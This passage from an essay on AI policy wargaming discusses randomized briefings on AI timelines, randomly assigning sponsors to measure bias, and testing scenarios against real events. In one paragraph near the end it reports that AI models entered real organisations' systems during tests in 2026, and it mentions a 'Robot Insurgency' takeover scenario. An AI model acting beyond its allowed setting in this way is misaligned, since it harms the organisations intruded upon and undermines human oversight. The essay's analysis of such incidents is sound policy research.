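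Dark Winter would have suited this approach. Its designers and J. Michael Lane disagreed about how many people each smallpox patient would infect. They could have written two briefings that differed only in that number and given them to different groups at random. If players wanted to vaccinate the whole population in advance with either briefing, the dispute would have mattered less to that decision than both sides thought. If they wanted to do so only with the higher number, officials would have known they needed better evidence on transmission before deciding.

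People who disagree about AI could do the same with the speed of progress. One side might write a briefing in which AI surpasses human researchers within a year, and the other a briefing in which this takes fifteen years. They should not compromise on a single scenario set at eight years, because both sides might find it implausible, and its results would not resolve their disagreement. Both sides would also have to agree on a neutral facilitator and promise to publish the results, whatever they were.

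Two experts who disagree about dates may still both assume that the main story is a race between the United States and China, and an exercise they design together would not test that assumption. A joint exercise also needs both sides to be willing, and someone who thinks the whole subject is fantasy has little reason to spend weeks designing a game about it.

### Assigning sponsors at random

Experiments help address the sponsor's effect on play, but the sponsor can still choose what the experiment varies. Reddie's *A (Very) Brief Introduction to (War)Gaming* lists sponsorship bias among the weaknesses of traditional wargames, along with problems with replication, sampling and adjudication. It adds that organisations often treat game designs as intellectual property and keep the data private, which stops others from repeating a sponsor's game.

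None of the experiments described here assigned the sponsor at random. Sponsorship was not random in the medical review of funding effects either, because companies had chosen which trials to fund.

A study that randomly assigned sponsors to designers would be fairly cheap if it stopped at the design stage. A researcher could recruit 80 designers, give them the same question about AI and draw lots to decide whether each designer's contract names an AI company or a charity worried about AI as the client. Judges who did not know the client would then mark whether each scenario favoured stricter regulation. With 40 designers in each group, the study could probably detect a difference at least as large as 80% of scenarios favouring stricter regulation in one group and 50% in the other.

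Such a study would measure how much designers adjust their scenarios to suit a client. It would miss the influence sponsors have by picking designers who already agree with them, because drawing lots removes that choice. To study selection, a researcher would have to let sponsors choose from a list of designers and compare the scenarios of those chosen with those of the rest.

### Checking scenarios against later events

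More runs can't show whether a scenario resembles the world, but real events sometimes can if the organisers wrote down their expectations first. Lin-Greenberg opens his article with two incidents from 2015. Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia responded with airstrikes on Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. These incidents fit his argument well, but he may have chosen them for that reason.

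A fairer test came in June 2019, when Iran shot down an American drone and the United States answered with a cyberattack instead of a military strike. Lin-Greenberg had the idea before the event, since a working paper with the same title as his article dates from 2018. President Trump's explanation matches what the drone teams said. "We had nobody in the drone," he told reporters, adding that a crew would have made a big difference. The incident is better evidence than an eighth game would have been, though it is only one case and another president might have acted differently.

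AI exercises have had a partial test of this kind. In 2026, several AI companies acknowledged that their models had entered real organisations' systems during tests. Anyone who had dismissed the idea of AI agents acting outside their intended setting should now take it more seriously. The incidents give much less support to Robot Insurgency, a far more destructive scenario. An event favours one scenario over another only to the extent that it was more likely under the first, and people who expected only limited accidents could say that 2026 went as they predicted.

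The incidents also do little to test the players' request for faster attribution, because the companies acknowledged that the models were theirs. Investigators could learn more by checking how long the organisations took to notice the intrusion, whether they knew whom to call, and whether they could cut off the affected systems without serious damage. RAND and other organisers could list such questions now, with the answers their players' discussions imply, and compare those answers with the record of the next incident.
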